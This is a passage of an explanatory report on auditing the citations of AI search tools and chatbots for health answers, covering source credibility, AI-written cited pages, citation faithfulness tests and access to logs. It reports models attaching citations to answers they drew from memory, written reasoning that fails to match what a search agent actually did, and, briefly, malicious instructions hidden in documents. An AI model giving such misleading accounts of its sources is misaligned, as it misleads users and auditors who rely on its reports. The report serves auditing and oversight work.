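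This looks far worse than Xu and colleagues' result partly because a single unsupported statement fails a whole answer. By the same standard, 58% of the overviews in Xu and colleagues' audit fail, even though 89% of the individual claims pass. SourceCheckup's figures also come from models that are at least a year and a half old. SourceCheckup's grader is reasonably reliable, with 88% agreement with three physicians according to *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2024), the preprint of the study.

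### Whether better sources went with better answers

The overviews in Agnoli and colleagues' audit earned 38.2% of the available points on the physicians' rubrics, scoring higher on accuracy (54.2%) than on completeness (21.6%). In 413 conversations that might involve an emergency, 94.9% of the overviews included advice to seek care with the right urgency.

For 2,065 questions, the physicians' rubric listed specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claims, such as advising blood tests every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The overview made at least one such claim in 22.2% of these cases. A vaguer criterion, that the answer should contain no factual errors, caught few of them. Of the overviews tested on it, 93.4% passed, and 28% of those that passed made a claim the physicians had warned against.

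GPT-4.1 did the grading. In a sample of 3,000 responses, it agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with one another (0.707 against 0.681, where 1 is perfect). Doctors evidently disagree a good deal, so matching them is a limited test of accuracy. The sample also covered only HealthBench's 34 general criteria, while 85% of the criteria in the audit each applied to only one question, and it is less certain how well GPT-4.1 judges those.

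The researchers then tested whether overviews with better sources gave better answers. They calculated rank correlations between three measures of the citations and the score for accuracy and completeness.

| Measure of the citations | Correlation with answer score |
|---|---|
| JAMA score of the cited pages | −0.05 |
| HONcode score of the cited pages | 0.10 |
| Share of checked statements supported | 0.01 |

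The HONcode result is the only encouraging one, and it accounts for about 1% of the variation in the ranks. Agnoli and colleagues suspect that the JAMA correlation is slightly negative because consumer health sites and blogs diligently print authors' names, whether or not their information is right.

They offer three possible reasons why grounding and answer quality were unrelated. The web pages may be out of date or depart from medical consensus. Gemini may answer mainly from its training. Or it may write the answer first and find matching pages afterwards. Telling these apart would require comparing Gemini's answers with and without retrieval, which the audit didn't do.

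Another possible reason lies in the rubrics. Omissions accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that the overviews lost, and completeness measures only omissions. A grounding check covers only the sentences in the answer, so an overview can link every sentence to a source that fully supports it and still leave out the warning that the physicians wanted. Comparing grounding with the harmful claims alone would be more informative.

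Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them, but the two groups answered different kinds of questions. The uncited overviews answered longer questions on average (73.5 words against 40.5). Google left citations out of 17.6% of overviews on high-risk questions and only 6.4% on low-risk ones. Overviews on high-risk questions scored better because those questions included the emergencies, where telling the user to get help earned many of the points. Given that mix, the uncited overviews should have scored about 43% and the cited ones 39%, but they scored 40.4% and 39.2%. Cited answers may therefore be two or three points better than uncited ones on comparable questions, although chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

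HealthBench questions are also much longer than ordinary searches, with a median of 31 words. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 1,714 single questions of up to 44 words, most results barely changed. But the gap on attribution disappeared, the share of overviews without citations fell from 9.4% to 5.8%, and grounding became weakly correlated with answer quality (0.06). Even these questions are longer than most of Xu and colleagues' trending searches, which typically had two or three words.

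### Better than the first page, worse than the first link

The apparent conflict between the two audits over source quality mostly disappears when both use the same comparison set. Xu and colleagues' domain scores combine expert and public ratings of news sites on a scale from 0 to 1. They can be used to compare the overviews' citations with progressively more of the ordinary results.

| Ordinary results included | Overview citations | Ordinary results | Difference |
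|---|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 | −0.037 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 | −0.017 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 | −0.006 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 | +0.034 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 | +0.110 |

Agnoli and colleagues used the first five results as their baseline, and Xu and colleagues' overviews are also slightly worse by that comparison. They do much better only against the whole first page, which had about 32 links, half of them to social media and other sites where anyone can post. Which comparison is fairer depends on the purpose. People rarely read past the first few results, so the top five are a good approximation of what an overview replaces. But an overview with eight citations has to go further down the ranking than the top five, and ordinary results also get worse there.

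The ratings also cover only 60% of the overviews' citations and 49% of the first-page links. Only 74 of the 7,583 overviews were about health. With a different rating, based on how news sites link to one another, the overviews had no significant advantage even over the whole first page. The safest reading of the two audits is that overviews cite sources about as credible as the top few ordinary results.

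The comparison set may also explain why studies disagree about social media. Hagar and Diakopoulos, in a 2026 conference presentation that Agnoli and colleagues cite, found that overviews on non-health topics rely more on content from ordinary users than traditional results do. Xu and colleagues found far less of it in overviews, where it made up 14.2% of citations, compared with 49.9% of first-page links. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compares overviews with only the nine or ten standard results and finds a smaller gap, 8.5% against 13.4%. An even narrower comparison, or different questions, could plausibly reverse the gap.

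### Government pages, YouTube and Google's account

Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, sent 11,500 questions to ordinary Google Search, AI Overviews and the Gemini 2.5 Flash chatbot in December 2025. They measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of pages two lists share divided by the number of distinct pages across both. The average between AI Overviews and ordinary results was 0.18, which means that lists of about nine pages shared fewer than three. Agnoli and colleagues' data give a similar Jaccard similarity of about 0.20, although the 44.4% from their audit looks much higher because it is a share of the top five only.

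Both AI systems were less likely than ordinary search to cite government and educational sites, and more likely to cite sites that Google owns. YouTube, the main example, was the most cited site in Xu and colleagues' audit, with 5.5% of the overviews' citations. Xu and colleagues scored whole domains, as did Grossman and colleagues, and Agnoli and colleagues left out videos, so none of the three audits shows whether the videos Google cites give sound medical advice.

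Xu and colleagues quote Google's description of overviews as "built to surface information that is backed up by top web results". Their data only partly support this, since 29.8% of the cited domains did not appear on the first page. But those domains had slightly higher credibility scores than the others (0.757 against 0.724), and far fewer of them were social platforms. Looking beyond the first page seems, if anything, to have improved the sources.

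Google has also removed some of its AI summaries after they put users' health at risk, according to a January 2026 report in *The Guardian* that Grossman and colleagues cite. Removing an answer protects the next person who asks that question, but it doesn't reveal how many similar answers remain.

One unreliable source can be enough to produce a false answer. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues asked who had won, and the overview declared Paul the winner. It cited several pages, but the only one that supported the claim was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account. Averaging credibility scores across all the citations would have made the overview look better sourced than it was.

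### Pages that a machine wrote

An auditor can also check whether the cited pages were written by people or by AI. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They used an automated browser to enter the questions on the public websites, because earlier research had found that the systems can answer differently through their APIs. They then used Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, to examine the 19,154 cited pages whose text they could collect.

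Pangram classed about 16% of the pages as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. Most of these pages were spread across little-known sites, and two-thirds of the sites involved had only one such page.

The true figure is probably higher than 16%. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts written by people, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. Correcting for these error rates with the method Agnoli and colleagues used for grounding raises the estimate to about 23%. That correction is too large if people wrote some of the 105 articles, because Pangram would then have missed fewer AI-written ones.

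Machine authorship is a weak sign of inaccuracy. Some of the pages flagged as AI-written were on PubMed Central, a US government archive of medical research, where a scientist may have used a model to polish the English of a sound paper. A program that scores domains would give such a page the top score, and one that penalised AI-written text would lower its score, but neither would check the findings. Allaham and Diakopoulos didn't test the pages' accuracy.

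They also had no comparison set, so 16% could just be the share of such pages in any search. An audit by Kakimov and colleagues, which *User First Intelligence* (2026) summarises, addresses this for AI Overviews. On questions about topics such as health and money, the overviews cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even after controlling for each document's rank.

### What a list of citations leaves out

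A site may be missing from the citations because the search never found it, because the model read its page but didn't cite it, or because its owner refused permission. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers, including *Nature*, Wiley and ScienceDirect, that Gemini never cited even though ordinary Google Search and AI Overviews both used them regularly. All 21 block Google-Extended, which websites can do to keep their pages out of Gemini's answers. An auditor who saw only the citation counts might have concluded that Gemini treats scientific journals as unreliable.

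Citations also don't show how much of an answer came from each page. According to *User First Intelligence*, an audit of five systems by Huang and colleagues found that AI Overviews drew less on the social media pages they cited than the number of citations would suggest. Even when a page closely matches an answer, only an experiment can establish whether the page influenced it.

An audit also records the answers one simulated user received. For a sample of 100 questions, Grossman and colleagues ran pairs of simultaneous searches and measured how similar the overviews' sources were. They also tested small changes of wording, such as "what's" for "what is", on 200 other questions. For these they used a different measure, rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of each list.

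| What differed between the two searches | Similarity of overview sources | Similarity of ordinary results | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.66 | 0.78 | Jaccard |
| City | 0.64 | 0.76 | Jaccard |
| Phone or desktop computer | 0.55 | 0.69 | Jaccard |
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0.86 | Rank-biased overlap |
| Small change of wording | 0.49 | 0.74 | Rank-biased overlap |

Two parents who ask the same question on different devices may therefore get noticeably different sources. Results from one researcher's signed-in browser matched the automated results about as closely as the automated results matched each other. This gives some support for the automated method, but one account can't show how results vary with search history.

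Sources change even more from day to day. When a search came up again on a later date in Xu and colleagues' audit, the two overviews' citations had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.16, and the cited pages were identical 0.24% of the time. Trending searches follow the news, so the sources cited for health questions probably change more slowly. Still, the audit's averages were stable when repeated searches were given less weight, which suggests that an audit of thousands of questions can show which sources a system tends to cite, even though it can't predict the sources for any one question.

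A single audit also can't distinguish a lasting citation pattern from the effect of a temporary setting. Agnoli and colleagues collected their answers in three days, and Google may have changed the system since. Repeating the same questions every week would reveal such changes, as long as the auditor kept some questions private so that a company couldn't tune its system to the published ones. Xu and colleagues ask companies to give researchers interfaces or data built for auditing. The most useful data would be a log of every page the system retrieved, showing each page's rank and whether it reached the prompt. An auditor could then tell whether an answer used a supplement seller's page because the search found nothing better or because the model chose it over a health service's page.

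## Testing whether an answer depends on its cited sources

A count of citations shows which pages a system displays, but those pages may have had no effect on the answer. A model could answer the parent's question about antibiotics from memory and then link to a national health service that agrees. That link is good enough for a parent who only wants to check the claim, but it would mislead an auditor who took it as evidence that the model treats the health service as credible. If the health service later changed its advice, the model might keep giving the old advice with a link to the updated page, which could be dangerous.

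### Correct and faithful citations

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited page supports the statement. A faithful citation must also point to a page that the model received and that causally affected the statement. Post-rationalisation is their term for a model answering from memory and then citing a page that happens to fit. The answer can look the same whether its citation is faithful or post-rationalised.

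The researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. The model first answered real Google queries using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then copied a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of a different passage and asked again. A bare phrase supports no claim, so the model shouldn't cite a passage just for containing it. Among the new answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when it was a random passage, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

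Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control in which they planted nothing. The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for something else, since it would cite them again anyway. The 55% figure may therefore be much too high. For relevant but uncited passages, the control rate was zero, and Qwen2.5 7B moved its citation to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of Wikipedia questions and for 3% on a set of web questions. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead.

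Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better, and one did slightly worse. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the planting test to training, with a penalty whenever the citation moves to the passage with the planted words. They acknowledge that once the words are in a passage, a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. The test measures how easily a citation moves, not how often the answer came from memory.

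In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured the use of memory more directly. They took a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had used its memory. In one example, the passages were changed to date the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, but the model still answered 1977 and cited three of the altered passages.

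Across six open-weight models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers that the researchers could classify came from memory. The four largest models attached a citation to at least 89% of their answers from memory, about as often as when they used the passages.

These rates depend on how believable the false number is. For Qwen2.5 14B, the rate was 8.5% when the researchers moved dates by two to five years and 17.6% when they moved them by more than a century. Rejecting an absurd date is good judgement, so the lower figure is the better estimate. An early version of the test left the true dates in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates. Among the Qwen models, the rate tended to rise with size, perhaps because larger models have memorized more. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so the rate for today's commercial systems is unknown.

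### Removing documents

An auditor can test a citation by removing the cited page, generating the answer again and checking whether the statement still appears. Answers also vary by chance, so the auditor should rerun the original prompt several times and try removing an uncited page of similar length. *DocTrace* (2026) includes a comparison of this kind for its system, which answers questions about long documents by building a graph of its evidence. Hiding the evidence it cited changed 82.8% of its correct answers, while hiding the same amount of uncited evidence changed 9.6%, so most of those answers depended on the cited evidence. *ProvenAI* (2026) scores the influence of cited sources separately from whether the answer is right and whether it cites the expected documents, since an answer can pass one of these tests and fail the others.

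Removing one page at a time can fail if two pages say the same thing. Suppose a model receives the three invented pages about a toddler's fever and writes that a fever doesn't always need treatment, citing only the public health service. The commercial publisher's page agrees, and the supplement seller's page disagrees. The table gives invented probabilities that the model would write this statement given each combination of pages.

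| Accurate pages in the prompt | Without the seller's page | With the seller's page |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Health service only | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Commercial publisher only | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The probability is 0.92 with all three pages and 0.90 without the health service's page, but it falls to 0.20 when both accurate pages are removed. The model was therefore relying on the advice those two pages share, and either page would have been enough. Removing the health service's page alone makes its citation look irrelevant to the answer because the other accurate page gives the same advice.

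ContextCite, a method that Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed, deals with overlap better because it removes many combinations:

1. Split the documents into parts, usually sentences.
2. Leave out a random selection of parts and calculate the probability, p, that the model would still write the original statement.
3. Repeat this with other random selections, typically 32 or more.
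4. Fit a simple formula that predicts the probability from the parts that were present.

The formula is

ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + Σ_j w_j v_j

where v_j is 1 if part j is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't, b is a constant, and the weight w_j measures how much part j contributes. The fitting method, called LASSO, sets weights to zero unless the data clearly require them. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one of the researchers' examples, 32 removals were enough for a prompt of 98 sentences.

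With only three whole pages, an auditor can try all eight combinations and does not need LASSO. Each weight is then the average change in ln(p / (1 − p)) from adding that page. The weights are 1.86 for the health service, 1.86 for the commercial publisher and −0.33 for the seller. Adding either accurate page multiplies the odds of the statement by about 6.4 on average, so the answer depends equally on both, although it cites only one. If the model had relied only on memory, all eight probabilities would be about the same and every weight would be close to zero.

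ContextCite can also expose manipulation. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in the documents, it ranked those instructions as the most influential part more than 95% of the time. But Abbas and colleagues found that on Qwen2.5 7B, it was no better than chance (AUC 0.51) at distinguishing statements based on the passages from statements the model wrote from memory. Their test included only 35 statements from memory, but the result is plausible because a passage can make a statement more probable even if the model would have written it anyway.

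ContextCite also needs the probability of a fixed piece of text, which commercial systems generally don't provide. An outsider would have to estimate it by counting how often the statement appears in repeated answers. Telling a probability of 0.92 from one of 0.20 would take about ten answers to each version of the prompt, but a four-in-five chance of telling 0.92 from 0.90 would take about 3,200 to each.

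### Changing the source's name

Removing a page removes both its text and its publisher's name, so it can't show whether the model trusted the publisher. To test that, an auditor keeps every word of the text and changes only the source:

1. Generate answers with the real names and web addresses.
2. Generate them again with the names and addresses hidden.
3. Swap the names, so that the seller's text appears under the health service's name and the other way round.
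4. Repeat each version with the pages in a different order.

If the answer changes when the source names are swapped, the model is relying on reputation. Such swaps revealed the strong preferences for certain shops described earlier. Graders should not see the names either. *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of how the presentation of documents affects citations, withheld titles, web addresses and publishers from the program that judged whether passages supported an answer.

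The text of a passage can reveal that its source has been swapped. A page that mentions "our drops", for example, is hardly credible as a health service's page. If the model detects the mismatch, the test measures its response to the mismatch rather than to the source. Short factual passages with no house style work best.

### Planting a contradiction

A source's name may not affect the answer until sources disagree. The auditor can therefore take two similar passages, change one detail so that they conflict, and attribute one to a strong source and the other to a weak one. The auditor should test each version of the detail under both sources, so that a preference for the more plausible version isn't mistaken for a preference for its source. The auditor then counts how often the answer follows the strong source, how often it follows the weak one, and how often it mentions the conflict.

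The planted detail has to be believable and unfamiliar. If the weak source recommends ten times the normal dose of paracetamol, a model may reject it based on medical knowledge, so the test wouldn't show whether the model trusts the source. Models can also detect the planted detail. In about a quarter of Abbas and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5 14B gave the false date from the passages but added that it looked wrong. Smaller models rarely did this.

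As in training, the weak source should have the better evidence in some of the conflicts. Auditors should run all these tests on private copies so their false pages don't reach real users the way the pages about bixonimania did.

### Answering without retrieval

Another test is to ask the same question with search switched off. If the answer changes, the retrieved pages as a whole affected it. Agnoli and colleagues' audit of AI Overviews did not include this test.

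An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because a model that knows a fact may still take it from the documents. In Abbas and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5 7B could supply 220 of the numbers without any documents, but when the documents contained a false number, it gave the false number in 191 of those 220 cases. An auditor therefore needs to alter the documents to find out whether the model relied on them or on its memory.

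### Cheaper evidence

These experiments take many runs, so auditors will want shortcuts. The simplest is to ask the model which sources it trusts, but Schuster and colleagues found that the reply sometimes contradicts the model's behaviour. Checking whether a cited page supports the statement doesn't work either. Abbas and colleagues found that programs that do this were no better than chance at identifying statements the model had made from memory. This was partly because the programs failed to detect that the altered passages contradicted those statements. But even a perfect checker would fail on ordinary pages, since a post-rationalised citation often points to a page that does support the statement.

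A model's attention weights might also predict how removing text would affect its answer. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, the weights did this nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama 3 8B, but poorly for Phi-3-mini. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) instead trains a program to make the prediction from the weights. Abbas and colleagues' best signal was the change in a model's certainty about a number when it received the passages. This signal had an average AUC of 0.79, but even at the best setting, more than half of its warnings were false alarms. It might help an auditor decide which answers to test first.

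Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, which may include why they preferred a page, but this record is incomplete. Khan and Bhuyan cite 2025 research on a method called VERITAS, which found that the written reasoning of two search agents didn't always match their searches, the information they retrieved or their answers. Companies may also show only a summary of the reasoning. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026), GPT-5.5 gave more references that checked out when it worked at high effort, and its summaries contained more signs of checking. But even among summaries with equal signs of checking, the references were better at high effort, so the summaries left out something that improved them. The study couldn't establish whether the checking described in the summaries helped.

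Auditors can still use a model's written reasoning to decide what to test. If the model writes that it ignored the supplement seller's page because the company sells the drops, an auditor can remove that disclosure from the page and see whether the answer changes.

### The records an auditor needs

*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet. He replaced table salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors couldn't retrieve the conversation, so they never learned exactly what the chatbot had told him. The paper argues that such harms are largely invisible because no record exists outside the company. According to *Emerging shadow health systems*, OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT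 about health.

A transcript would have shown the doctors what the chatbot said. To find out why it said it, an auditor needs a fuller log:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Whether the system searched, and its queries | Identifies answers that used no retrieved pages |
| Every page retrieved, with its rank and its relevance and credibility scores | Shows whether the system passed over a better page |
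| The pages it opened and rejected, and the exact passages in the prompt | Allows a rerun with one passage removed |
| Versions of the model, search index and instructions | Links a change in sources to an update |

Auditors need a record of the system's searches because some AI search engines present information without running a live search, according to research that Allaham and Diakopoulos cite. Even a complete log can't show that a retrieved passage affected the answer, since a model can ignore a passage in its prompt. Auditors therefore also need a test version of the system that accepts their own documents, so they can remove a page and see whether the answer changes. This version has to stay unchanged for several months. If the model is updated between two runs, the auditor can't tell whether the update or the removed page caused the difference.

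### Who could require access

DeVerna and colleagues want users to have a right to their own health conversations, and want companies to report harmful ones much as drug companies report side effects. But a company that reports on itself also decides what counts as harm, so they also call for independent researchers to have ongoing access to the deployed systems.

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to providing this. It covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Google Search. Approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, including risks to public health. This applies to a chatbot only if the service counts as a platform or search engine under the act. DeVerna and colleagues report that compliance has fallen well short of what the law requires. Researchers also can't obtain logs that a company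 never kept, and a right to data doesn't give them permission to run experiments with altered pages.

Britain's rules apply to Google and mainly protect publishers. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed two relevant requirements in June 2026. The *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) gives publishers control over the use of their search content in generative AI and requires Google to explain how it uses that content. It applies to AI Overviews, AI Mode and Google's broader AI services, according to the CMA's *Publisher CR final decision*. The *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to rank results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI features, and to be transparent about how it does so.

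The CMA's *Fair ranking CR notice* also requires Google to offer a way to settle disputes with publishers it has manually excluded from its index. This could help a small patient charity, but it could also help a supplement seller. Google can presumably still demote a seller for inaccurate advice if it applies the same standard to everyone. These duties mostly concern publishers, so they seem unlikely to help a medical researcher get the log behind an answer about a child's fever.

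In May 2026, a Munich court ordered Google to stop repeating false claims that its AI Overviews had made about certain publishers. DeVerna and colleagues report that the court treated the overviews as Google's own statements and rejected the argument that telling users to check the results removed Google's responsibility. The ruling is preliminary and contested, and it concerned reputations, not health. If other courts adopt the same reasoning, companies will have more reason to keep records of how their systems produced an answer. Hospitals and public health services can already demand logs and test access in their purchase contracts.

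### Developers' objections

Privacy is a serious objection, because a log of health questions can reveal a pregnancy, an addiction or a diagnosis. DeVerna and colleagues accept that access rules must specify who sees which data and under what protections. But most of the tests described here don't need users' data, since auditors can write their own questions. A company could also let approved researchers study real conversations on its own secure computers. Releasing only the lists of pages would be even safer, but then nobody could judge whether the pages suited the questions.

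Developers can also argue that ranking scores are trade secrets. An auditor can learn a lot from the order of the pages and the reason for each rejection, without the formula behind them. The Digital Services Act offers a reasonable compromise. A company can ask to change a request that threatens its confidential information, but it must propose another way to provide suitable data.

The strongest objection to openness is that it helps manipulators. A supplement seller that knew the exact weight of each marker could add the easiest ones first. Transparency rules that help a charity also help the seller, because both are publishers. Developers can reduce this risk by publishing general criteria and audit results while giving detailed scores and test questions only to approved auditors. Rewarding signs that are hard to imitate also reduces the risk.
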